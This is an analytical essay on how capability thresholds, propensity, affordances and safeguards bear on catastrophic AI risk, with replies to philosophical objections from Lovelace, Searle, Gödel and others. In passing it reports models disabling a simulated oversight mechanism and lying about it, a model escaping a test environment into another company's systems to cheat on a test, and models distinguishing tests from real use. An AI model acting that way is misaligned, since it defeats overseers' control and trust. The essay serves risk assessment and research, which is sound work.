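# Capability Thresholds and Other Criteria for Judging Catastrophic Risk from AI

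## What has to be judged, and the terms used

Safety policy for the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) covers a few severe dangers: help with biological or chemical weapons, attacks on computer networks, and AI systems that people can no longer control. Developers and regulators have to decide in advance which systems call for extra precautions, and most company policies base that decision on what a system can do. The developer sets a capability threshold, a level of skill that would be dangerous, such as enough practical biology to help an amateur make a weapon. It tests each new system against that threshold and promises stronger protections, or a halt, if the system reaches it. Twelve companies published or updated policies for managing these risks in 2025, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence that more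 than 100 experts helped to prepare.

Anyone deciding whether an AI system warrants concern about catastrophe, or checking someone else's decision, faces two questions. The first is whether AI's growing ability warrants concern at all. Some people think it doesn't, arguing that a machine only follows the rules people gave it, or only simulates decisions. The second, if concern is warranted, is whether ability is the right thing to measure. Someone can believe that AI is dangerous and still think that a test of skill is a poor guide to how dangerous a particular system is.

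Neither question is purely hypothetical. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that leading systems had reached gold-medal standard on International Mathematical Olympiad problems, and that one model had outperformed 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols. AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, could reliably finish some programming jobs that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year before. Leading systems still struggled to count the objects in an image, reason about physical space and recover from basic errors in long tasks. The length of task agents could handle had doubled about every seven months since 2019, so the half-hour figure was probably too low by the autumn, and some of the weaknesses may have shrunk too. In October, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) still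 noted that many proposed routes to the worst outcomes depend on abilities nobody has yet demonstrated.

### The terms

A *model* is the trained network, a computer program that turns inputs into text, predictions or other outputs. A *system* is the model together with its tools, permissions and safeguards. The distinction matters because a developer can change what the system can do without changing the model, for example by adding a web browser or withdrawing a password.

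*Capability* is what a system can do when someone, or the system itself, tries to get it done. The philosophical account in *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) is slightly stricter: a system has the capability to do something exactly when it would reliably succeed at it if it "tried". An occasional lucky success is therefore not enough, and a refusal does not show that the capability is missing. A model that refuses every request for attack software still has the capability if it would write working attack software once someone got round the refusal. Capability also depends on conditions. Bengio and colleagues point out that, in tests of hacking skill, a model's success at analysing source code does not reliably carry over to targets whose code the attacker cannot see.

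*Propensity* is what a system tends to do when several actions are open to it, while *capability* is what it can do. Neither term implies a mind, since an assessor can establish both from the system's outputs and their effects without settling whether it is conscious or has anything like a wish.

An *affordance* is a resource or opportunity that a system is given for acting on the world. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) lists internet access, the ability to run code and the ability to prompt other AI systems. Capability limits what a system can do, and affordances partly determine how close it gets to that limit in a given setting. Permissions narrow an affordance. For example, an operator who connects a system to a database can let it read the records but not alter them. A *safeguard* is any measure meant to prevent the system from causing harm, such as a filter that blocks requests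 for malicious software.

The safety standard ISO/IEC Guide 51 defines *risk* as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. The general management standard ISO 31000 defines it more broadly as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which includes opportunities as well as losses. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) give priority to the safety standard for advanced AI because the main aim in that field is to protect human life. Under the safety definition, knowing what an AI system can do is not enough to judge its risk, because someone must also estimate how likely the harm is and how severe it would be.

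*Catastrophic risk* is the chance of harm on the scale of mass deaths or very large economic or political damage. *Existential risk* is the chance of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Writers draw the boundaries differently. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) defines a catastrophic risk as one that affects about 10% of the world's population but allows recovery, and an existential risk as one from which humanity could never fully recover. The 10% includes people who are affected but not killed, and the paper's examples include mass unemployment as well as engineered pandemics. Two assessors can therefore agree on every fact about a system but disagree on whether its risk is catastrophic, because they count different kinds of harm.

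Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish three existential outcomes: extinction, a collapse of civilisation from which the survivors can never rebuild, and a permanent loss of human influence over the future, which could come about amid material prosperity. They also separate the outcomes that arrive with a catastrophe from those that do not. Let *C* stand for a civilisation-scale catastrophe, *E* for any of the three permanent outcomes, and *Q* for the probability of avoiding all three given that *C* happens. Then:

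P(*E*) = P(*C*) × (1 − *Q*) + P(*E* without *C*)

As an illustration, if the chance of a catastrophe is 10% and the chance of then avoiding every permanent outcome is 95%, the first term is 10% × 5%, or 0.5%. The second term covers permanent outcomes that occur without a catastrophe, such as people slowly surrendering decisions to machines. Evidence that AI could cause an enormous disaster bears on P(*C*) but does not settle *Q*, so an argument for existential risk through catastrophe must also explain why the survivors could not recover.

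### From ability to harm

An AI catastrophe usually requires five conditions. The system must be able to do something dangerous, a person or the system itself must try to do it, the system must have the necessary access, the safeguards must fail, and society must be unable to absorb the result. Most proposed criteria for judging AI measure one of these conditions.

| Link | What the assessor asks | Criteria that measure it |
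|---|---|---|
| Ability | Can the system do it? | Comparison with human performance; computation used in training; capability thresholds |
| Attempt | Will a person, or the system, set about it? | Propensity tests; judgements about likely misusers |
| Access | Can the system reach what it needs? | Review of tools, permissions and setting |
| Safeguards | Would anything stop it in time? | Tests of oversight and monitoring |
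| Absorption | Could society take the blow and recover? | Assessments of resilience |

A risk threshold is the exception because it is meant to cover all five links with one number, a limit on the probability of a given amount of harm.

Bengio and colleagues name three factors that must all be present for people to lose control of an AI system: sufficient capabilities, a harmful propensity, and a deployment environment that gives the system the opportunity. They break the environment down into the importance of what the system interacts with, the channels through which it can act, and the actions it has authority to take. Experts disagree along similar lines. Some think loss of control is implausible because AI will never have the necessary abilities, others because monitoring would catch dangerous behaviour in time. New evidence about ability would address only the first objection.

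European rules take a similar approach. *Recital 110* of the EU AI Act, part of the law's explanatory preamble, links systemic risk to a model's capabilities and reach, as well as to misuse, autonomy, access to tools, how the developer releases the model and whether its guardrails can be removed. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that the EU's non-binding Code of Practice for companies that provide general-purpose models requires signatories to examine propensities and affordances as well as capabilities.

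Sienicki and Sienicki warn against treating factors like those in the chain as a universal checklist or multiplying them into a single score, because different routes to harm need different ingredients. A malicious user, for example, can do great damage with a system that has almost no autonomy. The chain also fits badly with what Grey and Segerie call systemic risk, which is harm that emerges as AI spreads through society, such as the concentration of power in a few hands or a growing dependence on machines for thinking. (The EU's use of the term is broader.) These harms can occur without anyone attempting them and without a safeguard on any single system failing, so they depend almost entirely on the state of society.

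### One ability followed along the chain

Suppose a model can find an unknown flaw in an organisation's software, write code to exploit it, and move from the first machine to others on the network. Much of this resembles what AI systems have already done, and Bengio and colleagues describe two cases. In a contest run by DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, one AI system found 77% of the flaws the organisers had planted in real software, as well as flaws that were already there. In November 2025 an AI developer reported that an attacker had used its models to automate 80–90% of the work of an intrusion, with people stepping in only at critical decision points.

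In the first case, the model is on a sealed test network, and only the developer's own security staff can use it. Its hacking ability is dangerous and would probably meet a capability threshold for hacking. It is reasonable at this stage to keep the network sealed and think hard before widening access. Nobody outside the building is in danger yet, as long as the network stays sealed.

Whether a model's skill protects or harms people depends partly on who uses it. A hospital's security team can use the model to find flaws in the hospital's software and repair them before anyone else notices. An extortion gang can use the same model to cause harm. Even when users mean well, the system itself may take the harmful step. In a laboratory study that Bengio and colleagues cite, researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs". Some of the models disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and,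 when confronted, made false statements about what they had done.

The verdict also depends on what kind of access the gang has. If its version only answers questions in text, its members must carry out each step themselves. They can still do harm by acting on what they read, but their time and skill limit the damage. If the gang has an agent with an internet connection, the ability to run code and a cloud-computing account, a few people can attack many targets at once.

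Safeguards depend heavily on how the developer releases the model. When the model runs on the developer's computers, the developer can watch for attack requests and close the accounts behind them. Security researchers have found experimental malware that contacts an AI service while running, and the service's provider can disrupt such malware by suspending the attacker's account. If the developer has published the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its outputs), attackers can run their own copy offline, where no one can monitor it and the developer cannot recall it. An assessor who judged the hosted version tolerable would therefore have to assess the published version separately, even though both would score the same on a hacking test.

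The last change is to the target of the attack. An attack that costs a retailer with good backups a week of sales is a serious crime but far from a catastrophe. An attack on an electricity grid, or on a cloud service that banks and hospitals share, could injure people who have never heard of the company attacked. How far the damage spreads depends on whether operators can isolate the failure, run essential services by other means and restore what was lost. Even a long national blackout would not be an existential event unless something also prevented recovery.

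An assessor has to judge ability as well as access, safeguards and society. Ability is unlike the other links because enough of it can undo the protections that the assessor was counting on further along. A system that can break into other people's networks, for example, may also be able to break out of the network meant to contain it and gain the access that its operators withheld. *The Loss of Control Playbook* raises the possibility that advanced future systems could manipulate poorly informed users into granting them further affordances. Models have also become better at telling a test from real use, so a dangerous ability could go undetected until the system is already in use.

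That is the best reason for testing ability first, but ability is not a sufficient test. Sienicki and Sienicki are right that identical models can carry different risks in different settings. They also observe that broad access and poor oversight can give even a limited model substantial influence. A mediocre system that has the administrator's password to a power company's network doesn't need to break in, so its developer's hacking tests may not reveal the danger.

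## First check: can a machine that follows rules exceed its makers?

Some people reject concern about AI before looking at any test result, on the ground that a computer only follows rules. Their reasoning has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A computer does only what its rules specify.
2. People write the rules.
3. So a computer cannot surpass the people who wrote them.

If a machine that follows rules could not exceed its makers, an assessor could learn a system's limits from its makers' abilities, and there would be little point in testing for superhuman skill at hacking or virology. A catastrophe would still be possible, because some people already know how to attack a power grid, and thousands of copies of a machine that only matched their skill could run at once.

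The conclusion follows, though, only if rules cannot produce anything beyond the ability of whoever wrote them, and in one sense that is plainly false. A programmer can write out long multiplication in ten lines, and a computer following them can multiply two 100-digit numbers in a fraction of a second, which the programmer cannot do. Defenders of the argument usually mean that machines lack something else, such as originality, understanding or purposes of their own. The question here is whether a machine can succeed at a task where its makers would fail. Whether a system without understanding or motives can be dangerous is a separate question.

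Chris Gousmett, a retired information management professional, tries to supply the missing premise in *Is it possible that AI could outsmart humans?*, published in the Otago Daily Times. He compares AI to the system that reads number plates at a car park, which can do only one job. To design a system more intelligent than ourselves, he argues, we would already have to be more intelligent than that system, which is a contradiction. He accepts that a programmer could put something destructive into the code, so his argument leaves the danger of deliberate misuse in place. The history of the argument provides an answer to his point about design.

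### Lovelace's objection

Ada Lovelace made the classic statement on this question in 1843, when she wrote about the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage had designed. She wrote that the engine "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do whatever people knew how to order it to perform. She meant this as a warning against exaggerated ideas of the machine.

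Her claim was narrower than the way people now use it. In the same notes, she expected the engine to work out things that people find difficult or impossible to work out without error. Her example was the motion of the Moon. Astronomers had published values for about 295 of the numbers that describe it, and their results agreed exactly for only 101. She explained that people could give the engine a problem nobody had solved, as long as somebody knew the series of operations to go through. So Lovelace accepted that a machine could deliver answers its makers didn't have, but denied that it could come up with the method.

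Turing (1950) answered the objection that a machine can never do anything really new by saying that nobody can be certain their own original work did not grow out of what they were taught. He answered the objection that a machine can never take us by surprise by saying that machines surprised him frequently, mostly because he had not calculated carefully enough what to expect. He thought this second objection rested on the mistaken assumption that a mind that knows a fact also knows all its consequences. For example, anyone can learn the rules of chess in an afternoon, but the best players in the world do not know whether White can force a win.

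In *No Ghost in the Machine*, Halpern defends Lovelace and accuses Turing of failing to refute her. He argues that a computer can do everything we know how to order it to do and nothing else, so each impressive new feat demonstrates human progress in devising algorithms. He also attacks surprise as a test. A stage magician who makes an elephant vanish surprises the audience, but so would a magician whose elephant was still there when the curtain opened. He is right, since surprise depends on what the observer expected. Turing's point about consequences still holds, because it concerns what follows from the rules and how much work it takes to find out.

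Halpern is less convincing on chess. He says IBM's Deep Blue was not really playing chess when it beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, because the human game tests concentration, memory and the stamina to sit still for hours. This may be a fair point about the purpose of chess, but Kasparov still lost, and anyone judging whether a system is dangerous has to consider such results, however the machine reached them.

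### Wiener, Samuel and the draughts program

A better test than surprise is whether a machine can beat the person who programmed it. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the MIT mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) pointed to programs that had done this at draughts (checkers) after 10 to 20 hours of play and training. His thesis was that machines "can and do transcend some of the limitations of their designers". He granted that people may eventually be able to understand any machine they build, but he worried that they might understand it too late, because a fast machine could finish its task long before anyone had worked out what it was doing.

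Arthur Samuel, who had written a famous draughts program of this kind, published a refutation in *Science* that September. In a passage quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he wrote that a machine is not a genie and that "nothing comes out which has not been put in", apart from the occasional malfunction. He argued that any intentions a machine appears to have are the programmer's, or lesser ones derived from them by rules the programmer specified.

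Samuel's own program is the best evidence on who was right. A year earlier, Samuel, in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, had described how it worked. The program looked several moves ahead and gave each resulting position a score:

score = *w*₁*f*₁ + *w*₂*f*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*f*ₙ

Each *f* measures something about the board, such as one side's advantage in pieces, and each *w* is a weight that sets how much that measurement counts. The program then worked backwards from the scored positions, assuming that the opponent would always choose the move that was worst for the program, and played the move with the best outcome.

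The program improved with practice in two ways. First, it stored the scores of positions it had already searched. If it had scored a position by looking three moves ahead, and that position turned up at the end of a three-move search in a later game, using the stored score was in effect looking six moves ahead. Second, it changed its weights. As Wiener describes this method, a learning machine periodically reviews past games to find the weighting that best separates the wins from the losses.

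Samuel supplied the rules of the game, a sense of direction (so that the program would press on towards a win) and a list of measurements that might matter. The list was incomplete and partly redundant, and he did not specify the right weights because he didn't know them. He also left out standard openings and other human knowledge of how to play well. By his count, a program could learn to play a better game than its author in 8 or 10 hours of machine time. But in 1965 the program lost all four games of a match played by mail against the world champion, W. F. Hellman.

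This answers Gousmett's point about design. Samuel did not have to play draughts better than his program to build it. He had to recognise a win and write a procedure that kept whatever led to wins. Recognising success is often far easier than achieving it, so a designer who can recognise it can let a machine search for ways to achieve it.

Samuel was right, however, about the program's goal, which he fixed himself by scoring an advantage in pieces as positive. He noted that if he had reversed that sign, the program would have played to lose its pieces. Learning would then have made it better at losing them, without changing the goal. So "nothing comes out which has not been put in" is true of the program's goal, though not of its skill.

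That division is less reassuring than Samuel seems to have thought. Wiener imagined a learning machine that practises on war games in order to direct a nuclear war. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the machine may win on points in a way that destroys the country. It would be pursuing the goal its programmers gave it, and its skill would make their mistake worse. Halpern, though hostile to talk of thinking machines, accepts much of this. He concedes that enough layers of processing can make a robot's behaviour impossible to foresee, and that a designer's oversight may lead it to do something disastrous, but he insists that people are to blame. He may well be right about that, but blaming people doesn't make the disaster less likely.

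Samuel did not change his mind about Wiener. In *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, Samuel later observed that computers were taking over many tasks once thought to belong to people. He still called Wiener's concern with the dangers of automation an "obsession".

### Written rules and learned rules

Samuel chose his measurements by hand, so a reader of his program could at least see what it took into account. In 1959 he mentioned another approach, training a randomly connected network by reward and punishment, but he thought practical devices of that kind were a long way off. According to *Philosophy of AI* (2025), a handbook chapter, machine learning is now the standard method in AI, and the great improvements since about 2015 have come from neural networks with massive amounts of data and computing power.

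A neural network consists of many simple units. Each unit takes some numbers *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results with a constant *b*, and passes the total through a fixed function *g*:

output = *g*(*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ + *b*)

The outputs of some units become the inputs of others. At the start of training the weights are random and the network produces nonsense. For a model that produces text, the basic training then goes like this:

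1. The training program feeds the network a stretch of text with the next word hidden.
2. The network assigns a probability to each possible next word.
3. The training program compares these probabilities with the actual word and calculates the error, *L*.
4. It works out, for each weight, whether a small increase would raise or lower the error, and by how much.
5. It moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the error: *w* becomes *w* − *η*(∂*L*/∂*w*), where *η* sets the size of the step.

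The program repeats this an enormous number of times. Developers usually add further rounds in which they reward answers that people prefer or that pass an automatic check.

The phrase "it only follows rules" can now mean two things. People write the arithmetic inside the network and the procedure that adjusts the weights, and the computer follows both exactly. But the rules someone would need to predict the system's behaviour, such as when it will agree to write attack software or how it looks for a flaw, appear nowhere in the code. Training produces them as patterns spread over a vast number of weights. The argument's first premise is true of the arithmetic but its second is false of the behaviour, and the argument only seems to work because the meaning of "rules" changes between them.

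Turing had already drawn a similar distinction for human beings, between rules of conduct, such as "stop if you see red lights", which a person can knowingly act on, and laws of behaviour, the laws of nature that apply to a person's body. Every neuron in a chess master's head obeys physics, but that doesn't limit the master to what physicists know about chess. The arithmetic of a neural network resembles the laws of behaviour because it constrains everything the network does without providing instructions on how to do it.

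The confusion persists. Luka Zurkic writes in Daily Philosophy's *The Myth of Thinking Machines* that AI systems "operate solely within programmed parameters". But "parameters" is also the technical name for the numbers a network learns, which nobody programs.

Developers still have a great deal of influence over a model's behaviour, because they choose the training data, decide what to reward and write instructions that accompany a user's request. These measures make some behaviour more likely, but they don't specify it exactly, the way the program in Gousmett's car park specifies what the barrier will do. An inspector who read every line of a neural network's training code would still not know whether the finished model could help someone make a pathogen, so developers have to test for dangerous abilities.

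### Skill that nobody can write down

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who criticised AI research from the 1960s onwards, observed that experts rarely work from rules. An experienced driver or chess player sees what matters in a situation and responds, and written instructions leave out most of that skill. Since computers need explicit instructions, Dreyfus concluded that much of human skill was beyond them.

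The computer scientist Seymour Papert replied in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, accusing Dreyfus of treating his own inability to imagine an algorithm as a reason to believe that none exists. Papert was especially scornful of Dreyfus's explanation of why machines could play draughts but not chess. Deep Blue later beat Kasparov at chess, largely by searching positions at great speed, which is not how Kasparov played.

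Dreyfus had a stronger case against the AI research of his day, which *Philosophy of AI* describes as rule-based computation over symbols. If people cannot state the rules of a skill, they cannot program it by hand. Learning from examples avoids this problem because nobody has to state the rules. His observation about experts therefore helps to explain why learned systems overtook hand-written ones, but it is no longer a reason to expect a limit on machine ability.

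Dreyfus also held that human understanding depends on having a body and living in a world, and the evidence on this point is less one-sided. Andreas Matthias, replying to Zurkic, shows a chatbot giving sensible advice on how bright red bedroom walls might affect someone's sleep. He infers that a model can gain a working understanding of bodily experience from written accounts of it. But giving advice about sleep is a fairly easy test because people have written so much on the subject, and passing it is weak evidence that a system could carry out delicate laboratory work with robotic hands.

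### The argument from Gödel's theorem

The philosopher John Lucas, in 1961, and later the physicist Roger Penrose used mathematical logic to argue that the human mind surpasses any machine. Kurt Gödel had proved in 1931 that any consistent, sufficiently powerful logical system contains statements it can neither prove nor disprove. Lucas and Penrose argued that a person can see that such a statement is true, but a machine that follows the system's rules cannot prove it.

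Turing had discussed an early form of this argument in 1950, using a result of his own about computers. Suppose a machine *M* answers questions about other machines, such as "Will this machine ever answer 'Yes' to any question?" We can then build a second machine, *D*, that consults *M* about *D* itself and does the opposite of what *M* predicts. If *M* predicts that *D* will ever answer "Yes", *D* never does. If *M* predicts that *D* never will, *D* answers "Yes" at once. Any answer *M* gives about *D* is therefore wrong, so *M* can avoid error only by giving no answer.

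The limit is real and applies to every computer. Turing replied that nobody had proved the human mind is free of such limits. People often give wrong answers too. A person who finds a question that one machine gets wrong has beaten only that machine, since another may answer it correctly.

Lucas and Penrose face a further difficulty. Gödel's theorem applies only to a consistent system, so a person who claims to see that the unprovable statement is true must first know that the system is consistent. It is hard to see how anyone could know this about a system as complicated as their own reasoning. In any case, the questions that *M* must get wrong are built around *M* itself. A machine could get all of them wrong and still outperform every human expert at finding flaws in software.

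Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith also appeal to mathematics in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), but not to Gödel. They argue that human intelligence is an ability of a complex system, the brain and nervous system, and that nobody can model such a system mathematically in a way that would let a computer reproduce it. They conclude that a machine with intelligence equal to ours is impossible. Even if they are right about modelling the brain, their conclusion follows only if a machine can't match human performance without reproducing the system behind it. That is false for chess and draughts. It may be closer to the truth for the whole range of human intelligence, but catastrophic risk doesn't depend on the whole range. Matthias gives the example of atomic bombs, which people fear even though they are not replicas of minds.

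### What the results show, and the limits that remain

The claim that machines cannot exceed what people put into them is most useful when stated so that results could contradict it. The First Things essay *AI Doesn’t Know What It’s Doing* states it this way, arguing that AI is backward-looking because it depends on existing knowledge, and that it "cannot advance human knowledge in any theoretical sense".

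Taken literally, the claim was already false in 1996. That year EQP, a theorem-proving program that William McCune had written at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem that mathematicians had been trying to solve since the 1930s. It did so by applying rules of inference that people had written, without any machine learning. A defender could narrow the claim to say that AI cannot create new theories, since the essay also says that AI cannot create new visions of reality. The narrower claim is harder to test, and it matters less for risk, because an attacker does not need a new theory of computation to break into a hospital's network.

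Mathematics is a good place to look for evidence because people can check a proof without trusting its source. A program called a proof checker can verify each step of a proof written in a formal language, although a person must still confirm that the formal statement matches the intended problem. Until a proof has been checked this way or by independent specialists, a developer's announcement that its system has solved an open problem is only a claim, because a model can produce a long, fluent proof with a mistake in the middle. Competition results are more reliable because graders can compare answers with known solutions, but they are weaker evidence of originality because those solutions already exist.

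The virology result that Bengio and colleagues reported is also relevant, because the engineers who built that model are unlikely to have outperformed most virology experts themselves. The skill also matters directly for catastrophic risk.

The sceptics have a stronger case when they point to unreliability. Wiener noticed that the draughts programs were clumsy at finishing off a beaten opponent, because they applied the same strategy throughout the game even though it no longer suited a nearly empty board. Modern systems have related trouble, for example with long tasks. *Philosophy of AI* lists causal reasoning and reliability among the weaknesses of machine learning, along with overfitting (matching the training examples so closely that performance suffers on new ones). It adds that the method's limits have proved less restrictive than researchers long thought.

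An assessor should take these failures seriously without treating them as a safety margin. They lower the chance that a system could carry out a long, unfamiliar plan by itself. They offer much less protection when a person can correct the errors, or when an attacker can try a thousand times and needs to succeed only once. Unreliability can also cause harm directly. First Things predicts that the real danger will come from overconfident people who give AI systems more responsibility than the systems can handle, for example in power grids.

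People disagree about whether AI will ever have general intelligence, partly because they mean different things by it. One definition in *Philosophy of AI* measures intelligence by an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, which makes it a matter of degree. Halpern means thinking in the fullest sense, and no test score would persuade him that a computer does that. *First Things* compares AI with the early telescope, whose makers kept improving their lenses without knowing that diffraction, the spreading of light waves, would eventually limit what any telescope could resolve. AI may face a similar limit. But telescopes still showed things that no human eye could see, and a limit on AI would give protection only if it fell below the dangerous abilities.

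## Second check: can a system that only simulates decisions be dangerous?

Many people accept that machines can outperform their makers but still see no reason to fear them. They argue that a machine has no understanding, consciousness or desires. In their view, it can print "I have decided" but cannot decide anything, so it cannot choose to harm us. This is a better objection than the one about rules, because it doesn't depend on AI being bad at anything.

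### The Chinese Room

The classic argument comes from the philosopher John Searle's *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), which responded to work at Yale on programs that answered questions about short stories. In a typical story, a man's hamburger arrives burnt and he storms out of the restaurant without paying. Asked whether he ate the hamburger, such a program could answer that he didn't, although the story never says so. Some researchers concluded that the program understood the story.

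Searle imagined himself locked in a room, knowing no Chinese. People outside pass him three batches of Chinese writing and an English rulebook that tells him how to match the symbols by shape and which ones to hand back. He doesn't know that the batches are background information, a story and some questions, or that the symbols he hands back are answers. He becomes so skilled at following the rules that his answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he still doesn't understand any Chinese.

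The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* reduces this to a short proof, which in plain words runs:

1. If running the right program were enough to understand Chinese, anyone who ran it would understand Chinese.
2. Searle could run it without understanding Chinese.
3. So running the program is not enough.

The most common reply is that Searle is only one part of a system, and that the whole (the man, the rulebook and the notes) understands Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the rulebook, do all the work in his head and walk out of the room. He would then be the whole system and would still not understand Chinese. Other critics say that running the program might create a second mind, just as one games console can run two characters who know different things. On that view, we cannot infer from Searle's ignorance of Chinese whether the second mind understands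 it.

Philosophers have argued about the Chinese Room for more than forty years. An assessor doesn't need to settle the debate, because Searle's story assumes that the answers are perfect. He wrote that a system could have human capacities in some area without any *intentionality*, the property beliefs and desires have of being about something. The Chinese Room therefore doesn't support any claim about what AI will fail to do. If the questions were about how to grow a dangerous virus, the man in the room would send out correct instructions without understanding them.

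### From the room to superintelligence

In 2014 Searle used the argument against *Superintelligence*, in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom warned that machines far more capable than people might destroy humanity. Searle's review, *What Your Computer Can't Know*, dismissed the idea that such machines could rise up and kill us by themselves. *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"* (Hibbard, 2014) quotes him as writing that they have "no intelligence, no motivation, no autonomy, and no agency".

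Searle anticipated the reply that behaviour is what matters. He agreed that nobody need care whether a computer that flies an aeroplane is conscious. But he argued that if the worry is a superintelligence with malicious motives, the malice has to be real, which requires consciousness. He is probably right about malice in the ordinary sense of the word, but his conclusion applies only to malice. In another passage, in The Hedgehog Review's *John Searle and the Threat of Artificial Intelligence* (2014), he said it was easy to imagine a conscious person programming robots to kill every human in sight.

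The same review attacked the philosopher Luciano Floridi, whose view is useful here because he agrees with Searle that computers cannot think. In a letter to The New York Review of Books, Floridi described today's smart technologies as ordinary artefacts that outperform us at more and more tasks "despite being no cleverer than a toaster". They succeed largely because people have rebuilt the world to suit them. Elsewhere he gives the example of a dishwasher, which can clean plates without washing them the way a person does because engineers put the plates inside a box where spraying hot water is enough.

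Floridi later called AI "agency without intelligence". By an agent he means something that responds to its surroundings, can change its state without an outside trigger, and can adapt how it responds. None of that requires understanding, so on this view too a mediocre system can become dangerous if people give it enough access. In his published answer to the letter, Searle discussed whether information can exist without conscious minds but didn't address the point about what machines can achieve.

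Jerry Kaplan, who teaches at Stanford University, gave a popular version of the objection in *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, published in Persuasion in the summer of 2026. He wrote that computers have no goals apart from their instructions, that a superintelligent one would wait for input, and that any other behavior is a bug. His example was a recent incident in which an OpenAI model broke out of a test environment and into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, to cheat on the test, and then simply reported its results.

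Kaplan may be right about the model's goals, but his reading offers little reassurance. On his own account, a program with no ambitions of its own got into another company's systems while carrying out an assigned task. Calling the cause a bug doesn't limit the damage. Kaplan does say that AI can be dangerous and needs regulation, and he is mainly objecting to the idea of a machine that wakes up and decides to exterminate us.

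*Why Kant Wouldn't Fear AI* (Egginton, 2023) makes a related argument, drawing on the philosopher Immanuel Kant, that a being can choose only if it can stand back from its experience and consider alternatives. Egginton says a chess program cannot do that, or regret an option it didn't take, because it has already explored every option. This is wrong, since chess programs can examine only a tiny fraction of the possible games. But even if he is right that a program never chooses, it can still capture a human opponent's queen.

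### The simulated storm

In another comparison that people still repeat, Searle argued that we shouldn't expect a computer simulation of understanding to understand anything, just as we don't expect a simulated rainstorm to drench us. Applied to risk, the argument is that a simulated decision to attack is no more harmful than a simulated storm.

A simulated storm gets nothing wet because the model only represents rain with numbers. The comparison with weather fails when the output is itself information, because a good enough simulation of the process then produces the real output. A program that simulates an accountant adding up a column of figures produces the actual total, which is correct or incorrect regardless of what went on inside the program. The same is true of a chess move, a translation, a guessed password or a piece of attack software. Searle said his adding machine had calculating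 capacities but no intentionality, and it still produced real sums.

Information can also have physical effects if someone connects the computer to equipment. If engineers let a storm model control the gates of a dam, a mistake in the model could flood the valley below. Searle's own paper discusses a similar case. Some critics had suggested putting the computer inside a robot, so that it would learn what words mean by seeing and touching things. Searle answered that he could sit inside the robot and shuffle symbols as before, without knowing that some came from its camera and others drove the motors in its arms and legs. This may well show that the robot has no understanding, but it could still hammer nails or hit someone without anyone inside it intending to.

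In his 2014 review, Searle wrote that a computer model of a heart only simulates one, but an artificial heart duplicates the real heart's power to pump blood. This distinction gives a better test than the storm does. For any dangerous process, an assessor can ask whether the system has the causal power that does the damage. A burglar breaks into a computer network by sending commands that the target machine will carry out. An AI agent with an internet connection sends the same commands, so in this respect it is more like an artificial heart than a storm model.

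Searle would object that a program's only causal power is to produce the next state of the computation. His critics reply that this is true only of a program that is not running, because a computer running a program is a physical machine with physical effects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that the philosopher David Chalmers parodied Searle's reasoning by arguing that following a recipe cannot produce a cake, because recipes are only symbols, symbols cannot make anything crumbly, and cakes are crumbly.

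A simulation is harmless when its output has no way to affect the world, as on a sealed test network. But output can also affect the world through a person who reads it and acts on it. If a bank's staff always follow the software's advice on loans, an applicant it recommends refusing won't get the loan, even if the software is described as only simulating the decision.

### Competence without malice

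The computer scientist Stuart Russell makes the central reply in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. Suppose you examine a program's code and predict that running it will lead to a plan that destroys humanity, much as running a chess program leads to a plan that defeats its opponent. You then learn that the program will also be conscious. Russell says this would not change your prediction, and he concludes that competence is what matters.

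His example assumes that the program would produce such a plan, which is usually what an assessor wants to find out. The example gives no reason to think that any actual system would. It does show that once you know how a system will behave, learning whether it is conscious would not help you judge how dangerous it is.

Hibbard reaches a similar view from more ordinary cases. He points out that computers that drive cars endanger people, which is why Google put so much effort into the safety of its self-driving cars. A computer that ran the world economy would be far more dangerous, again without any malice. In a passage quoted in an online discussion, *Searle vs Bostrom* (Forumite, 2022), Chalmers proposes avoiding the dispute about minds by measuring intelligence purely by behaviour. He argues that systems with apparently superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not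 they were truly intelligent.

Some of those who most firmly deny that machines can have minds accept that a system can be dangerous even if it only simulates decisions. Hanna (2024), in *The Myth of AI, Existential Threat, Why The Myth Persists*, gives ten arguments that no digital computer could match the human mind, even in principle. But he also warns that nuclear and biological weapons, which have no intelligence, could kill everyone, and that people who believe in intelligent machines may put computers in charge of these weapons.

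### Goals without desires

Bostrom argues that a machine without desires could work against the people in charge of it, which someone might doubt even after accepting the points about weapons and cars. His argument rests on two ideas, and neither requires the machine to hate us.

The *orthogonality thesis* holds that almost any level of intelligence, meaning skill at predicting and planning, can go with almost any final goal. For example, reversing one sign in Arthur Samuel's draughts program would have made it play to lose its pieces, with its ability to learn intact. Hot Air's *You should be terrified of superintellligent machines* (2014) reproduces an extract in which Bostrom compares AI with an alien. An alien that evolved would probably care about something we recognise, such as food, injury or offspring, but an AI need not care about any of them.

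Orthogonality is a claim about what is possible, so we can't use it to predict which goals training produces. It does imply that we can't infer from a machine's high intelligence either that it would be wise enough to leave us alone or that it would want to dominate us. Kaplan also rejects the second inference, so he and Bostrom are closer on this point than Kaplan's tone suggests.

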